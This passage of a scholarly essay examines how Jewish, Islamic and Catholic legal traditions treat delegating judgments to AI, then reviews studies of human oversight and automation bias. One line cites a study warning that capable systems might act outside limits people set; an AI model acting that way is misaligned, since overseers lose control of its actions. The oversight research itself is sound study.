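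Abraham wins most of these exchanges, but his whole case depends on the narrow point that nobody has to obey a posek. On a body with binding authority, such as a Sanhedrin made up of machines, he says only that "perhaps there is room for such a discussion." Parole boards and benefits agencies are much more like a Sanhedrin than like a rabbi answering questions. A prisoner, for example, cannot take his case to another parole board. In March 2025 a reader asked Abraham whether a religious court should count a machine's opinion as one of its votes. He replied, "Who told you to set aside your own view?", which does not answer the question. Maimonides forbids a scholar to join a court before he knows who the other judges are, and a judge could hardly claim to know a machine colleague if its manufacturer replaced it twice a year.

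### Nevins on agents and liability

Nevins begins his responsum with the law of agency. In rabbinic law an agent counts as the person who sent him, so a man can betroth a woman or buy a Passover lamb through somebody else. But an agent who carries out a religious duty must have that duty too. The Talmud discusses food that a Jew has to place somewhere to extend how far he may walk on the Sabbath. Sending it by elephant or monkey is invalid unless he has arranged for a qualified person to receive it. Later rabbis relied on this exception when they let non-Jewish couriers carry bills of divorce.

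Nevins infers that a machine may do the middle part of a task if a person who has the duty both begins and completes it. He applies this to ritual, visiting the sick and supporting the poor. The rule also describes decision support well. In Arkansas after 2016, an assessor began the process but no person completed it. I am applying his rule to a state program here, though Nevins probably has personal acts of kindness more in mind.

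Under another rule, if one man sends another to steal an ox, the thief is liable rather than the sender, because the thief should have obeyed God instead. In the Talmud, Ravina limits this rule to agents who are themselves subject to the law, and Rav Sama limits it to agents who could have refused. Their example is a courtyard, which can legally acquire things for its owner. A courtyard has no duties and cannot refuse anything, so if it acquires stolen goods, the owner is liable. Nevins thinks that AI, at least for now, is like the courtyard, so a person must answer for what it does. That could be the designer, manufacturer, seller or user, depending on who was most responsible for the action, and several of them may share the blame.

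Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka read the law differently. Writing in an Israeli journal in 2018, they compared the passenger in a driverless car to a man walking behind a pack donkey. The donkey goes its own way, so the man is less responsible for it than for an ox he has yoked to a plow. In their view, passengers are not liable for accidents they could not have foreseen. Nevins admires the analysis but worries that it makes people less responsible for machines as the machines become more independent. He quotes Aharon Lichtenstein, a prominent Orthodox rabbi, who warned that a brilliant thief could rob people through an autonomous system and owe them nothing. Nevins therefore falls back on the general command to do what is "right and good."

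These rules determine who is liable, but they do not forbid delegation, just as a person may own a courtyard despite being liable for it. Nevins needs other reasons for his conclusion that "only humans have the right and the responsibility to make life and death decisions." One is that commanders might use autonomous weapons more freely if nobody held them personally responsible. Another is that Jewish law demands exceptionally strong evidence before anyone may kill. A legislature could address the first concern by naming a responsible officer, and a sufficiently accurate machine might meet the standard of evidence.

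His remaining reason is that moral agency belongs to beings with bodies, who know they will die and can feel guilt. He finds precedents in discussions of the golem, the artificial man of Jewish legend. Zvi Ashkenazi, who died in 1718, asked whether a golem could count toward the ten people needed for communal prayer. He decided it could not, and argued that killing one would not be murder because no human being had given birth to it. His son Jacob Emden compared the golem to an animal in human shape, partly because it could not speak. Computers can now speak well, so that part of Emden's argument does not apply to them. Ashkenazi's point about birth would exclude every machine, but it does not explain why one must be born to judge well.

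Nevins departs from his conclusion in some cases. He wants humans to be consulted about life and death unless the delay would endanger life, and he proposes rules for a car that cannot avoid a fatal collision. The car should generally protect its own passengers, following Rabbi Akiva's teaching that your life comes before another's. Like the Southern Baptists, he relies on a general rule that people settle in advance. That may be the best anyone can do when a decision must be made in half a second, but time pressure does not excuse the officials who adopted the Arkansas formula.

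### Could litigants accept an algorithm?

Jewish law is less strict than canon law about unqualified judges, at least in disputes over money. *Mishnayos Sanhedrin Perek 3 Mishnah 2*, a passage from the law collection on which the Talmud comments, describes a litigant who offers to accept as judge his own father, his opponent's father, or three cattle herders who know no Jewish law. Rabbi Meir lets him change his mind later, while the other sages hold him to his word. Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Sanhedrin.3.2* notes that the rabbis assumed herders were thieves who grazed their animals on other people's land. Yet Rabbi Meir and the other sages agree that such people may judge if the litigants accept them.

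The parties' consent can therefore make up for a judge's ignorance, family ties or presumed dishonesty. If two merchants may submit their dispute to three herders who are presumed dishonest, it seems perverse to forbid them to use a program that covers all of Jewish commercial law.

The sages' rule applies even to a person whom no court would accept as a judge. In the passage that Sefaria translates, the rabbis of the Talmud note that someone might have applied the rule only to the fathers, who can judge other people, and they explain that the Mishnah states the dispute twice to rule out this reading. So a program's unfitness to judge anyone would not by itself exclude it. But all the rabbis' examples are human beings, who can listen to the parties and feel ashamed of a bad decision, and extending the rule to a machine is a large step.

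Merchants may be able to let a program settle a payment without treating it as a judge. Suppose they agree that one will pay the other whatever a ton of wheat costs on Friday. The market sets the amount, but it isn't judging between them. They could promise in the same way to pay whatever figure a program produces. Jewish law would then enforce their promise, and the program would need no legal standing. Maimonides comes close to this when he lets a man enforce his own rights without going to court. If the other party complains and the judges find that the man acted lawfully, they let the result stand. In disputes over money, then, the right outcome is sometimes enough, even if no judge decided it.

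I think this is the better way to understand an algorithmic arbitrator, but it limits when one could be used. Both sides have to agree freely, which is doubtful if an insurer writes the program into a contract that its customers never read. The Talmud's rabbis favored letting each litigant choose one judge and having a third chosen jointly because, as Sefaria explains, people accept a ruling more readily from judges they have chosen. Jewish law also limits what a person can consent to, since a man can promise away his money but cannot agree to his own execution.

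Tammy Dobbs never accepted the formula that cut her care. Arkansas could argue that it accepted the formula on behalf of all its residents, much as Abraham's community might appoint a herder as a judge. But the sages held a litigant to his own word. Holding Dobbs to the state's word would require a further argument about what a government may promise for the people who depend on it.

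## Judges and trustees in Islamic law and ethics

Muslim jurists, like the rabbis, wrote detailed rules about who may judge. But Muslim writers on AI usually begin with the broader idea that God has entrusted human beings with their powers and will hold them accountable for how they use those powers. If a judge holds authority in trust, he may not be free to pass it on, even to something that would use it better.

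### What God entrusted, and to whom

The Arabic word for something entrusted is *amanah*. In Quran 33:72, God offers the trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which refuse it out of fear, and human beings take it on. In 4:58, God commands people to return what others have entrusted to them, and to judge justly when they judge between people. Traditional commentaries link this verse to the key of the Kaaba, which Muhammad gave back to its hereditary keeper after taking Mecca. The related idea of *khilafah*, stewardship under God, comes from 2:30, where God tells the angels that he is placing a deputy on earth. In 38:26, he gives David the same title and tells him to judge with truth.

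In *AI Robot Judges and Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), the Iranian scholars Masoudian, Kazemi and Arabshirazi use such verses to argue against robot judges. They reason that only human beings can bear the trust, so God's commands address only the *mukallaf*, a sane adult whom religious law holds responsible. Because judging is one of the things God commands, they conclude that a machine cannot hold a judge's office and falls outside the concept of a judge.

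The Quran also addresses the jinn, invisible creatures who can obey God or sin, so Islamic theology already includes responsible agents who are not human. This complicates the claim that only human beings can be morally responsible. The argument should rest instead on whether God holds a being to account. That version is hard to refute, because no test of a program could show that God will judge it.

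The argument has a larger gap. It shows that a machine has no duty to judge, but scales have no duties either, and merchants settle disputes with them every day. Deriving a non-delegation principle from amanah requires a rule about what trustees may hand over. Islamic law has such a rule for deposits. Someone who agrees to look after a neighbor's gold may lock it in a strongbox, but he may not give it to a stranger without permission or a pressing reason. If he does and the gold disappears, he must pay for it.

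A machine judge is closer to the stranger than to the strongbox, because a strongbox only keeps the gold where the trustee put it, while the Arkansas formula determined how much care Tammy Dobbs got. However, the rule lets a trustee hand over the gold if its owner agrees, and it is not obvious who owns an official's power over Dobbs. It could be God, the public or, in some sense, Dobbs.

Amanah may be too general to settle questions such as who should set bail. Al-Tabari, a commentator who died in 923, recorded several opinions about what the trust in Qur'an 33:72 was, including religious duties and the property people leave with one another, and he preferred a reading that included them all.

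Qur'an 4:58 can also support delegating judgment to algorithms. Ibn Taymiyya, a jurist who died in 1328, read the verse as an instruction to rulers to give each public office to the most suitable candidate. He judged suitability by trustworthiness and strength, meaning whatever ability the office required. On his reading, a ruler who keeps a poor judge when he could have a better one has betrayed a trust. Ibn Taymiyya assumed that all the candidates were people, but a ministry could cite him to justify using a very accurate program.

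Fazal similarly argues in *AI and Islamic Jurisprudence* that in recent fatwas, muftis (the scholars who issue them) too often treat AI as a neutral tool and weigh its benefits and harms without considering the companies and governments behind it. A mufti could address this by asking who holds the trust when a ministry buys a program from a foreign firm that can change it at will.

### The qualifications of a qadi

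Al-Mawardi, a Baghdad jurist who died in 1058, lists seven conditions for a qadi in *The Ordinances of Government*. A qadi must be an adult man, of sound mind, free, Muslim, of upright character, able to see and hear, and learned in the law. Al-Mawardi wants a judge who can resolve difficult cases, so he requires more soundness of mind than the minimum that makes someone legally responsible. Some of the conditions concern ability and others status, as with the dayan.

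A machine might meet the conditions about ability. Fatema Muhammad (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Applications on Judges*, reports an argument that sensors could replace a judge's hearing and speech, and that an intelligent system remembers better than a person. She rejects the argument because she thinks such systems still lack most of what the jurists required. Muhammad teaches in Mansoura, Egypt, at a faculty of Al-Azhar University, part of the most prominent institution of Sunni learning.

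A program would be better than any qadi in one respect, because it does not get angry or hungry. According to Benchikh (2026), in *Judicial Decisions in the Context of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, Muhammad forbade judges to rule while angry, and jurists extended this to hunger, thirst and anything else that clouds thought.

Benchikh, of the University of Algiers, classes AI as a technical expert whom a judge may consult. His precedent is Mujazziz al-Mudliji, who was known for reading family resemblance. Mujazziz saw two pairs of feet sticking out from under a cloth and said they belonged to relatives, which pleased Muhammad because the two were father and son. Benchikh thinks a court may similarly use software to analyze fingerprints or DNA. But he requires the judge to verify the system's inputs and outputs, which few judges could do with a modern AI model.

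A well-known hadith, a report of Muhammad's words, divides judges into three kinds. A judge who knows what is right and rules accordingly will enter paradise, but one who knows it and rules unjustly, and one who judges in ignorance, will go to the fire. Al-San'ani, an eighteenth-century Yemeni commentator, took this to condemn the ignorant judge even when his verdict happens to be correct. On his reading, a judge who signs a program's output without understanding the law behind it would be condemned even if the output were correct. The program cannot be punished, which is part of what Muslim critics mean when they say that it cannot answer for a ruling.

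### One reward for a mistake

According to another hadith, a judge who does his best to reach the right ruling gets two rewards if he succeeds and one if he is mistaken. This effort is called *ijtihad*, a qualified scholar's own work of deriving a ruling from the sources of Islamic law. Al-Khattabi, a tenth-century commentator, explained that the judge who errs is rewarded for the effort, because ijtihad is an act of worship, and not for the error. He limited this reward to people with the learning to attempt ijtihad.

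The effort therefore has worth even when the verdict is wrong, which a concern for accuracy alone could not explain. A qadi who tries hard in ten cases earns nineteen rewards if nine verdicts are right and sixteen if six are. Accuracy counts, but most of the reward comes from trying. A qadi who let a program decide all ten cases would have done no ijtihad and would earn none of these rewards, even if every verdict was correct.

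Fatema Muhammad finds the same idea in the Quran's story of David and Solomon, who both judged a dispute over a flock that strayed into a field at night. God gave Solomon the better answer but says that he gave both men judgment and knowledge. She reads the verses as praising David for his effort and Solomon for finding the right ruling, and adds that nothing like this happens when an intelligent system judges.

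But the reward goes to the judge, and a man whom a conscientious qadi wrongly imprisons gets none of it. In a hadith that Benchikh quotes, Muhammad says that he rules on what he hears, that one litigant may argue better than the other, and that anyone who wins his brother's property in this way has won a piece of hellfire. A careful ruling does not make a wrong result right, and the winner has to give the property back. The two-reward hadith is therefore good evidence that judging has value for those who do it, as the objection from formation holds, but weak evidence that litigants should prefer a human judge who makes more mistakes than an algorithm.

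The principle that a qadi earns a reward for doing his best doesn't clearly require him to avoid machines. If a reliable program is available, doing his best probably includes consulting it.

Some medieval scholars, including al-Ghazali, thought that where no text settles a point of law, God has not fixed one answer in advance, so every qualified scholar who does his best is right. If they were correct, accuracy would matter even less, because a machine could not be more accurate than a qadi on points that have no single right answer. Their opponents answered that the hadith plainly refers to mistakes. Even al-Ghazali's view covers only open questions of law. Much of a court's work is deciding questions of fact that do have one right answer, such as whether a tenant paid his rent.

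### If a Catholic can be chief justice

Modern states have dropped or narrowed several of al-Mawardi's conditions. A. R. Cornelius, a Catholic, was chief justice of Pakistan for most of the 1960s, and Malaysia appointed its first women to the sharia courts in 2010. If the jurists were wrong about sex and religion, or right only for their time, the requirement that a judge be human may be no more permanent.

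The seven conditions varied between jurists and over time. Abu Hanifa, the founder of one of the four Sunni schools of law, allowed women to judge financial cases because courts accepted their testimony in them. Fazal describes how early jurists expected a mufti to be capable of ijtihad, but by the middle of the thirteenth century, people who only followed the opinions of earlier scholars were commonly allowed to issue fatwas. Ibn Daqiq al-'Id, a jurist of that century, defended this by arguing that stricter requirements would cause hardship. A government with years of unheard cases could make the same argument today for using algorithms to decide them.

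Masoudian and colleagues concede that today's judges mostly match the facts of a case to laws that someone else has written, and that a machine could conceivably be designed to do the same. The objection that a machine lacks ijtihad would therefore also apply to many human judges, who hardly practice it.

Al-Mawardi left being human off his list of conditions because he took it for granted. He therefore gave no argument for it, which makes it easier to question than the conditions he defended.

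A better reply is that every state still requires its judges to be sane adults, the conditions that make a person a mukallaf. Reformers have admitted more of the people who can answer for a judgment, but no one who can't. Appointing a machine would be more like appointing a child than like appointing a woman or a Catholic. This seems right as an account of the reforms, but it does not show that whoever judges must also answer for the judgment. A minister could answer for the machine, as a father answers for some of what his child does.

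Freedom may be the most useful of the old conditions for judges, though it became obsolete when states abolished slavery. Al-Mawardi argues that a slave has no authority over himself and so cannot hold authority over others. The argument is repugnant as a reason to exclude a human being, but it describes software accurately. A program belongs to somebody, who can retrain it to judge differently. The argument would therefore hold even if the program judged better than any qadi. A state might partly meet the objection by freezing the program and forbidding anyone to alter it, but the program would then belong to the state.

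Al-Mawardi adds that a slave may still give fatwas, because a fatwa carries no authority over anyone. By his reasoning, being owned would bar a program from judging cases but not from advising people who ask it about fasting.

### Agents and liability

A *wakil*, or agent, acts for someone else, for instance by buying a house or collecting a debt. The Mejelle, the Ottoman civil code of the 1870s, which drew on Abu Hanifa's school, requires an agent to be of sound mind and able to understand what he is doing. He need not be an adult, so a sensible ten-year-old can be an agent, although he is not yet a mukallaf.

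Current AI models seem to meet that low standard if only their behavior counts. Benchikh would say that they do not, because they lack intent and will. Whether a program meets the standard hardly matters when it only passes on a decision. Jurists distinguished an agent from a messenger, who just repeats what someone else has said, and a letter can do a messenger's job. A program that orders flour whenever the price falls below a figure the baker has set is not much more than a letter, while one that negotiates with the miller is closer to an agent.

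Even a valid agent would not be a judge. A qadi exercises the ruler's authority over people who may object, and traditionally he could appoint a deputy only if the ruler had allowed it and the deputy was fit to judge.

Lawyers also disagree about whether AI could have legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and owe obligations in its own name. Benchikh reports that opponents fear it would let manufacturers and users escape liability. Supporters answer that legal personality has never been the same as being human, since slaves were human but did not have it. The *waqf*, a charitable endowment that many jurists treat as owning property and owing debts, is a further example from Islamic law. But a waqf cannot sin, and if somebody steals from it, God will question its trustee. Legal personality would let a court collect money from an AI system without making it a mukallaf.

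The Mejelle distinguishes between doing harm directly and causing it indirectly. A person who does harm directly must pay for it even if he did not mean to, while someone who causes it indirectly pays only if he was at fault. If a man digs a pit in a public road without permission and another man throws a sheep into it, the thrower pays. If the sheep walks in by itself, the digger pays, though he would owe nothing if he had dug the pit on his own land.

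An AI system that harms someone cannot pay compensation, so a court would look for a person or company at fault, such as the seller of an untested program. Nevins's comparison of AI to a courtyard makes it easier to hold someone liable, whereas under the rule about the pit, a hospital that used an approved program with proper care might owe the patient nothing. A legislature could fill this gap with a public fund, much as many classical jurists charged certain honest errors by human judges to the treasury. Compensation is therefore not much of an obstacle to machine judges. The critics who appeal to amanah are concerned instead with a judge's personal accountability, which a treasury cannot take on.

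### The case for machines in routine matters

Masoudian and colleagues also present the best argument for the other side before rejecting it. Islamic law distinguishes duties that each person must perform, such as prayer, from communal duties, which lapse for everyone else once enough people have performed them. Judging is a communal duty. According to this argument, God cares more that disputes are settled by the proper standards than about who settles them, so a machine that met those standards would fulfill the duty.

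Later jurists of the Shafi'i school, another of the four, discussed a case that tests this argument. Washing and shrouding the dead are both communal duties. These jurists said that if people saw angels washing a corpse, they would still have to wash it themselves, because God had commanded them to perform the act. But if the angels had shrouded it, nobody would need to do so again, because the purpose of a shroud is to cover the body.

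Whether a machine may judge depends on whether judging is like washing the dead, which a person must do, or like shrouding them, where only the result matters. The hadith about the two rewards suggests that a person must judge, since al-Khattabi calls a judge's effort worship. The purpose of courts suggests that only the result matters, at least for someone who just wants to know which of two neighbors owns a wall. The answer may well vary from case to case, which would explain why even writers who refuse to let machines judge would give them other official work.

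*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Positions Conditional upon Justice (‘Adālah)*, an Iranian study of Shia law, distinguishes between two kinds of office that require an upright character. In some, according to the study, uprightness is only a means to getting the job done properly, and people judge it by outward conduct anyway. A limited AI system that performs correctly can fill these posts, which include scribe, witness and collector of *zakat*, the religious tax that supports the poor. No machine qualifies for offices where uprightness matters in itself. The study favours trusting more capable systems with less, because they might act outside the limits that people have set for them.

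The distinction is useful but hard to apply. Someone has to decide who owes zakat and who is poor enough to receive it, and a collector who makes either decision is also exercising judgment.

Fatema Muhammad reports more direct arguments for machine judges, namely that programs would clear the court backlog, apply the same provisions to everyone and show no favoritism. She answers that faults and hacking could outweigh these benefits, that somebody could rig a verdict by entering false data, and that some facts emerge only when both parties appear before a judge. Her last point is the most persuasive, but it has little force when the facts are undisputed.

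She describes a plan for such cases in Dubai. In 2018, Ahmed Saif, who headed the emirate's civil court, announced plans for a "smart judge" in police stations and airports. It would read out a minor charge and question the accused. If he confessed, it would give its verdict within minutes, and he could pay the fine on the spot. If he objected to the verdict, the case would go to a human judge. Saif said about 70 percent of cases were simple.

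Under the plan, nobody would have had to accept the machine's verdict. This resembles the Mishnah's rule for herders, who could judge only litigants who had agreed to them. But the agreement may not have been free, since a man with a flight in forty minutes might well confess to something he had not done.

Dubai introduced a more cautious system for rental disputes in July 2023. According to Masoudian and colleagues, it analyzes the case and drafts a preliminary judgment, but a human judge must review and approve every ruling before the parties receive it. This satisfies their own proposal, which lets judges use such systems at any stage and admit the output as evidence, so long as the judge alone gives the final judgment. It would also satisfy Ezadi Fard (2023), who allows AI in Iranian courts only as the judge's tool. The approval requirement alone does not show whether judges in Dubai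 actually weigh the drafts.

### What the fatwa bodies have said

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes from the body with the widest reach, since the academy belongs to the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, an association of Muslim-majority states. Meeting in Doha that May, its council ruled that AI is permissible by default, subject to six conditions. These include a lawful purpose, protection of public and private rights, and honest and transparent use. The council did not mention judges or muftis, and a fully automated benefits office could meet all six conditions. It also recommended a study on whether to grant AI legal personality.

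The silence is notable because Shawki Allam, a former grand mufti of Egypt, had given the same session a paper that addresses delegation. Fazal reports that Allam let muftis use AI for research but ruled out a robot mufti. Allam thought a robot cannot properly understand a particular case, assign it to the right category of law, or notice how customs differ from place to place. These objections all concern ability, and he raised legal capacity and liability separately, as questions about AI in general.

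National bodies have been stricter about fatwas. In *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, Egypt's state fatwa office, Dar Al-Ifta, says that Muslims may not rely on AI for a fatwa. Its reasons are mostly practical: the answers may be wrong or contradict established rulings, and no current program has a scholar's flexibility in applying the law to changing circumstances. Grand Mufti Nazir Ayyad, who issued the Arabic text on September 22, 2025, says there that no program has this flexibility "so far." That leaves his successors free to rule differently, and muftis have changed their rulings on other technology. According to Fazal, one South Asian mufti first held that a loudspeaker invalidated the prayers of those who used it, then later allowed it while advising against it.

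Ayyad has not tried to keep AI out of the work altogether. At a conference the month before, he said that fatwa councils, not technology companies, should supervise AI systems that give fatwas. This implies that he expects people to use these systems.

Other authorities take similar positions. Jordan's Iftaa' Department, in *Artificial Intelligence An Assistant or a Mufti*, lets muftis use AI to draft fatwas and search for earlier opinions. It adds that a mufti sometimes has good reason not to answer, and that no machine, however advanced, can judge when he does. That seems too strong, because AI models already decline some questions, though they may do so at the wrong times. Universiti Malaysia Kelantan's *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas* also limits AI to a supporting role. *Ustadz AI tidak Bisa Menjadi Rujukan Agama* (Layli, 2026), a reader's post on a news site,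 reports that an official at Indonesia's religious affairs ministry said questions needing a fatwa should still go to religious scholars.

Egyptian officials have continued to warn against relying on AI for religious rulings. Vetogate's *عالم أزهري يحذر من خطورة استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الإفتاء (فيديو)* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an adviser to the grand mufti compared asking AI for a fatwa to seeking treatment from someone who is not a doctor. The comparison holds only as long as the machine knows less than the specialist. Shorouk News' *أمين الأعلى للشئون الإسلامية* (2026) reports that on December 1 the head of the country's Supreme Council for Islamic Affairs said AI tools are not an approved religious reference.

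Dar al-Ifta's fatwa also lists the qualities a mufti must have, beginning with being a legally accountable Muslim. Better software would not remove this objection. Ayyad does not base his conclusion on the condition, perhaps because the practical reasons seemed sufficient. A later mufti who thought that programs had overcome the practical problems would have to decide whether the condition bars them from giving fatwas or only requires an accountable Muslim to take responsibility for the fatwas they produce.

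## The line between helping a human decide and deciding for one

Nearly all the religious authorities who reject delegation accept decision support. Muftis may use AI for research, Catholic doctors may use it for diagnosis, and Dubai's rent judges start from drafts it writes. Their position therefore depends on the line between support and delegation, which is easy to cross. A caseworker who weighs a program's advice carefully at first may start signing whatever it produces when files pile up.

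### Five arrangements

A program may supply only *information*. A food-aid office's software might flag a pay stub that does not match the income on a form and leave the caseworker to investigate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system like this for the main American food-aid program. In the simulation, 80 percent of flags point to real errors and reviewers correct 80 percent of the real errors they review, so about 64 flags in 100 lead to a correction. Both rates are assumptions, not findings, but the second allows for reviewers missing errors that the software has flagged.

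A *recommendation* goes further by suggesting a decision. A bank's program marks a loan application "decline," for example, but nothing happens until a loan officer decides. A *default* takes effect unless a person steps in. For example, a home-care agency's system enters 20 hours a week for a client, and those hours apply from Friday unless a nurse changes them.

In a *decision with appeal*, a program refuses a claim for help with rent, but the claimant can ask a person to review the refusal. In a *decision without appeal*, an online lender's program rejects a loan application, and nobody at the firm can change the answer.

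| Arrangement | Capacity | Accountability | Standing | Attention | Formation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information (food aid) | No objection | Caseworker answers | No objection | No objection if she reads the whole file | Slight risk that she reads only what the software flags |
| Recommendation (bank loan) | No objection if the officer weighs the advice | Officer answers | No objection | Depends on the officer | Some risk |
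| Default (care hours) | Applies whenever the nurse does nothing | Nurse answers, perhaps for a file she never opened | Nurse has authority but may not use it | Applies whenever she does nothing | Greater risk |
| Decision with appeal (rent) | Applies unless someone appeals | Office answers, but gives its own reasons only on appeal | Applies, unless the refusal is only provisional | Met only for those who ask | Reviewers see only disputed cases |
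| Decision without appeal (online loan) | Applies fully | Managers answer for the system as a whole | Hardly applies to a private lender | Applies fully | No judges left to train |

A nurse who considers a client's file and leaves the default 20 hours unchanged has made a decision. If she was off sick that week, the default stands without her judgment, but the agency's records may look the same. A default can therefore be either support or delegation, depending on whether someone considered it. The same is often true of a recommendation, since a loan officer can click "decline" without reading anything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual classification, which describes a person's role but not whether she exercises judgment: she is "in the loop" if she approves each decision, "on the loop" if she monitors the system and handles exceptions, and "over the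 loop" if she sets its objectives and reviews its overall performance.

How much an appeal helps depends on the objection. Aquinas's account of equity requires someone who can make exceptions, and an appeal provides one. Leo XIV condemns systems that exclude people with no possibility of appeal, which suggests that he too gives appeals some weight. But *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) points out that many people lack the means and knowledge to request a human review, and that the harm may come before the review does. Anyone who thinks every claimant has a right to human attention cannot accept a system that gives it only to those who complain.

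The lender's arrangement is the harshest, but the objection from standing barely applies to it, because nobody needs to hold an office to refuse to lend his own money. The man who is refused can also apply to another lender, unless all the lenders use the same program.

### Conditions for a real decision

A person who signs off on a machine's output makes a real decision only if she has time to consider the case, access to the reasons for the output, authority to depart from it, and responsibility for the result. A loan officer without authority only passes the output on. Without time or reasons, she cannot judge it. If she never has to answer for a refusal, she might still judge well, but she has little incentive to make the effort.

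Legislators have asked for something similar. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. In those that called for "meaningful" oversight, the term generally meant that reviewers could override the algorithm, understood how it worked, and weighed all the relevant information instead of depending on the output. These three conditions don't include responsibility for the result, which Protestant and Muslim writers would probably put first.

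Green concluded that reviewers mostly could not do what these policies expected. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. His evidence predates today's AI models, but later experiments have tested versions of each condition.

### What reviewers do

More time does not by itself make people better judges. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) planted errors in emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, then asked 2,784 online workers to check the figures. The time workers spent had almost no relation to their accuracy. They caught 82 percent of the mistyped figures but only 31 percent of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts. This is a problem for human review, because software can catch typing errors, and a caseworker is there mainly to notice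 when a rule does not fit. Officials might do better, though, because they should know their own rules more thoroughly than online workers do.

AI assistance can also help people judge better in less time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people reviewing debt cases of the kind courts decide when the debtor never responds. With its help, reviewers spent over 25 percent less time on each legal requirement, and their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points. They made 62 percent fewer errors about the balance owed at the time the lender wrote off the debt.

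That assistant gave reviewers citations, and explanations may work differently. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, found that written reasoning from the AI made people more willing to accept its correct suggestions but less likely to reject its wrong ones. Neither study compared citations with explanations, but a difference is plausible, because a citation directs the reviewer back to the file, while a fluent explanation may convince her that she doesn't need to look. People who are given an AI's reasons should therefore have access to the evidence as well.

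People who are free to overrule a program may still make bad decisions. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for loans or jobs. Some worked alone. Others had advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The professionals often overruled the programs, but they were as likely to follow the generic one as the fair one. Those who worked alone tended to favor women, while those advised by the generic program discriminated against them.

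The researchers describe this as aversion to algorithms, not automation bias. The professionals knew how each program treated gender, could ignore the program, and were paid according to how well the applicants they chose performed. Their decisions were real by most of the four conditions, but still discriminatory. Religious writers who insist on real human decisions should therefore not promise that those decisions will be fair. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that checks by individuals are not enough, and recommends showing decision-makers data on their own record and setting guidelines on when to override a program.

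A little extra work can also weaken a reviewer's authority. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one, and this group rejected fewer figures. Their accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. Still, an office that demands written reasons for every override but none for agreement makes agreeing easier. Canon 1579 avoids this by requiring church judges to give reasons whether they accept or reject the experts' conclusions.

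Some evidence suggests that people check more carefully when the result matters to them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. The size of a reward may matter less than its design. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference in the emissions experiment, but *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that redesigned incentives significantly reduced overreliance among 180 participants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists accountability, the task and the interface among the factors that seem to affect automation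 bias.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each had seven or ten seconds to say whether an aircraft was friendly, and then usually received advice from what the researchers described as an AI or a human analyst. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the trials analyzed, and the public in 9 percent. The researchers cautiously credit the cadets' training. But the cadets were also much better at the task. They answered correctly 77 percent of the time in practice rounds, against 52 percent for the public, which is barely better than guessing. People who can judge for themselves are better able to reject bad advice, as the objection from formation implies.

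Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate. If that holds generally, it is hardest to ensure that people are actually making the decisions when the system is most accurate. One remedy that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists is to make reviewers reach their own judgment before they see the output. A care agency that did this for every client would lose most of the time it had hoped to save, but it could do it for a random sample of clients.

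### Whether a signature only shifts blame

Green also argues that human oversight rules protect the wrong people by moving accountability from the agency leaders who choose a system to frontline staff who have little power over it. If a nurse signs 200 default awards a week and one client comes to harm, the agency can point out that she approved the hours. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that someone can remain formally responsible while the system affects what she notices and how confident she feels.

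The usual reply is that a signature keeps somebody answerable. The client has a person to question, and the nurse has a reason to refuse to sign. An experiment on blame, *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), gives this some support. When people followed selfish advice, observers shifted slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one (average scores of 35.7 and 37.8), so a machine does not seem to be an especially good excuse. But this only shows that people will blame the nurse, and Green's complaint is that she may not deserve the blame.

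The hadith about three judges condemns the man who judges in ignorance, which seems fair if he could have declined the post. A nurse with 200 files to read and a mortgage to pay is much less free to refuse the work. Maimonides places a duty on whoever appoints the judge, and Leo XIV wants responsibility defined at every stage, from the people who develop a system to those who rely on it. On either view, the director who set the nurse's workload must answer for the files she had no time to read.

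A person who signs a decision claims to have judged the case. If nobody has judged it, the agency would do better to admit that the program decided, name the director who answers for the decision, and offer a real appeal. A strict non-delegation principle forbids both this and the sham signature, but the sham signature also deceives the client.

### Drawing lots

The strictest version of the principle would forbid any procedure from settling a matter about people without a human judgment. This is difficult for religious writers to defend because their own scriptures let people draw lots. According to Proverbs 18:18, casting lots ends quarrels and keeps powerful rivals apart. In Acts 1:26, Matthias is chosen by lot over another candidate to replace Judas as an apostle. The Mishnah describes priests who raced up the altar ramp for the privilege of clearing the ashes. After one pushed another,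 who broke his leg, the court had the priests draw lots for the task instead.

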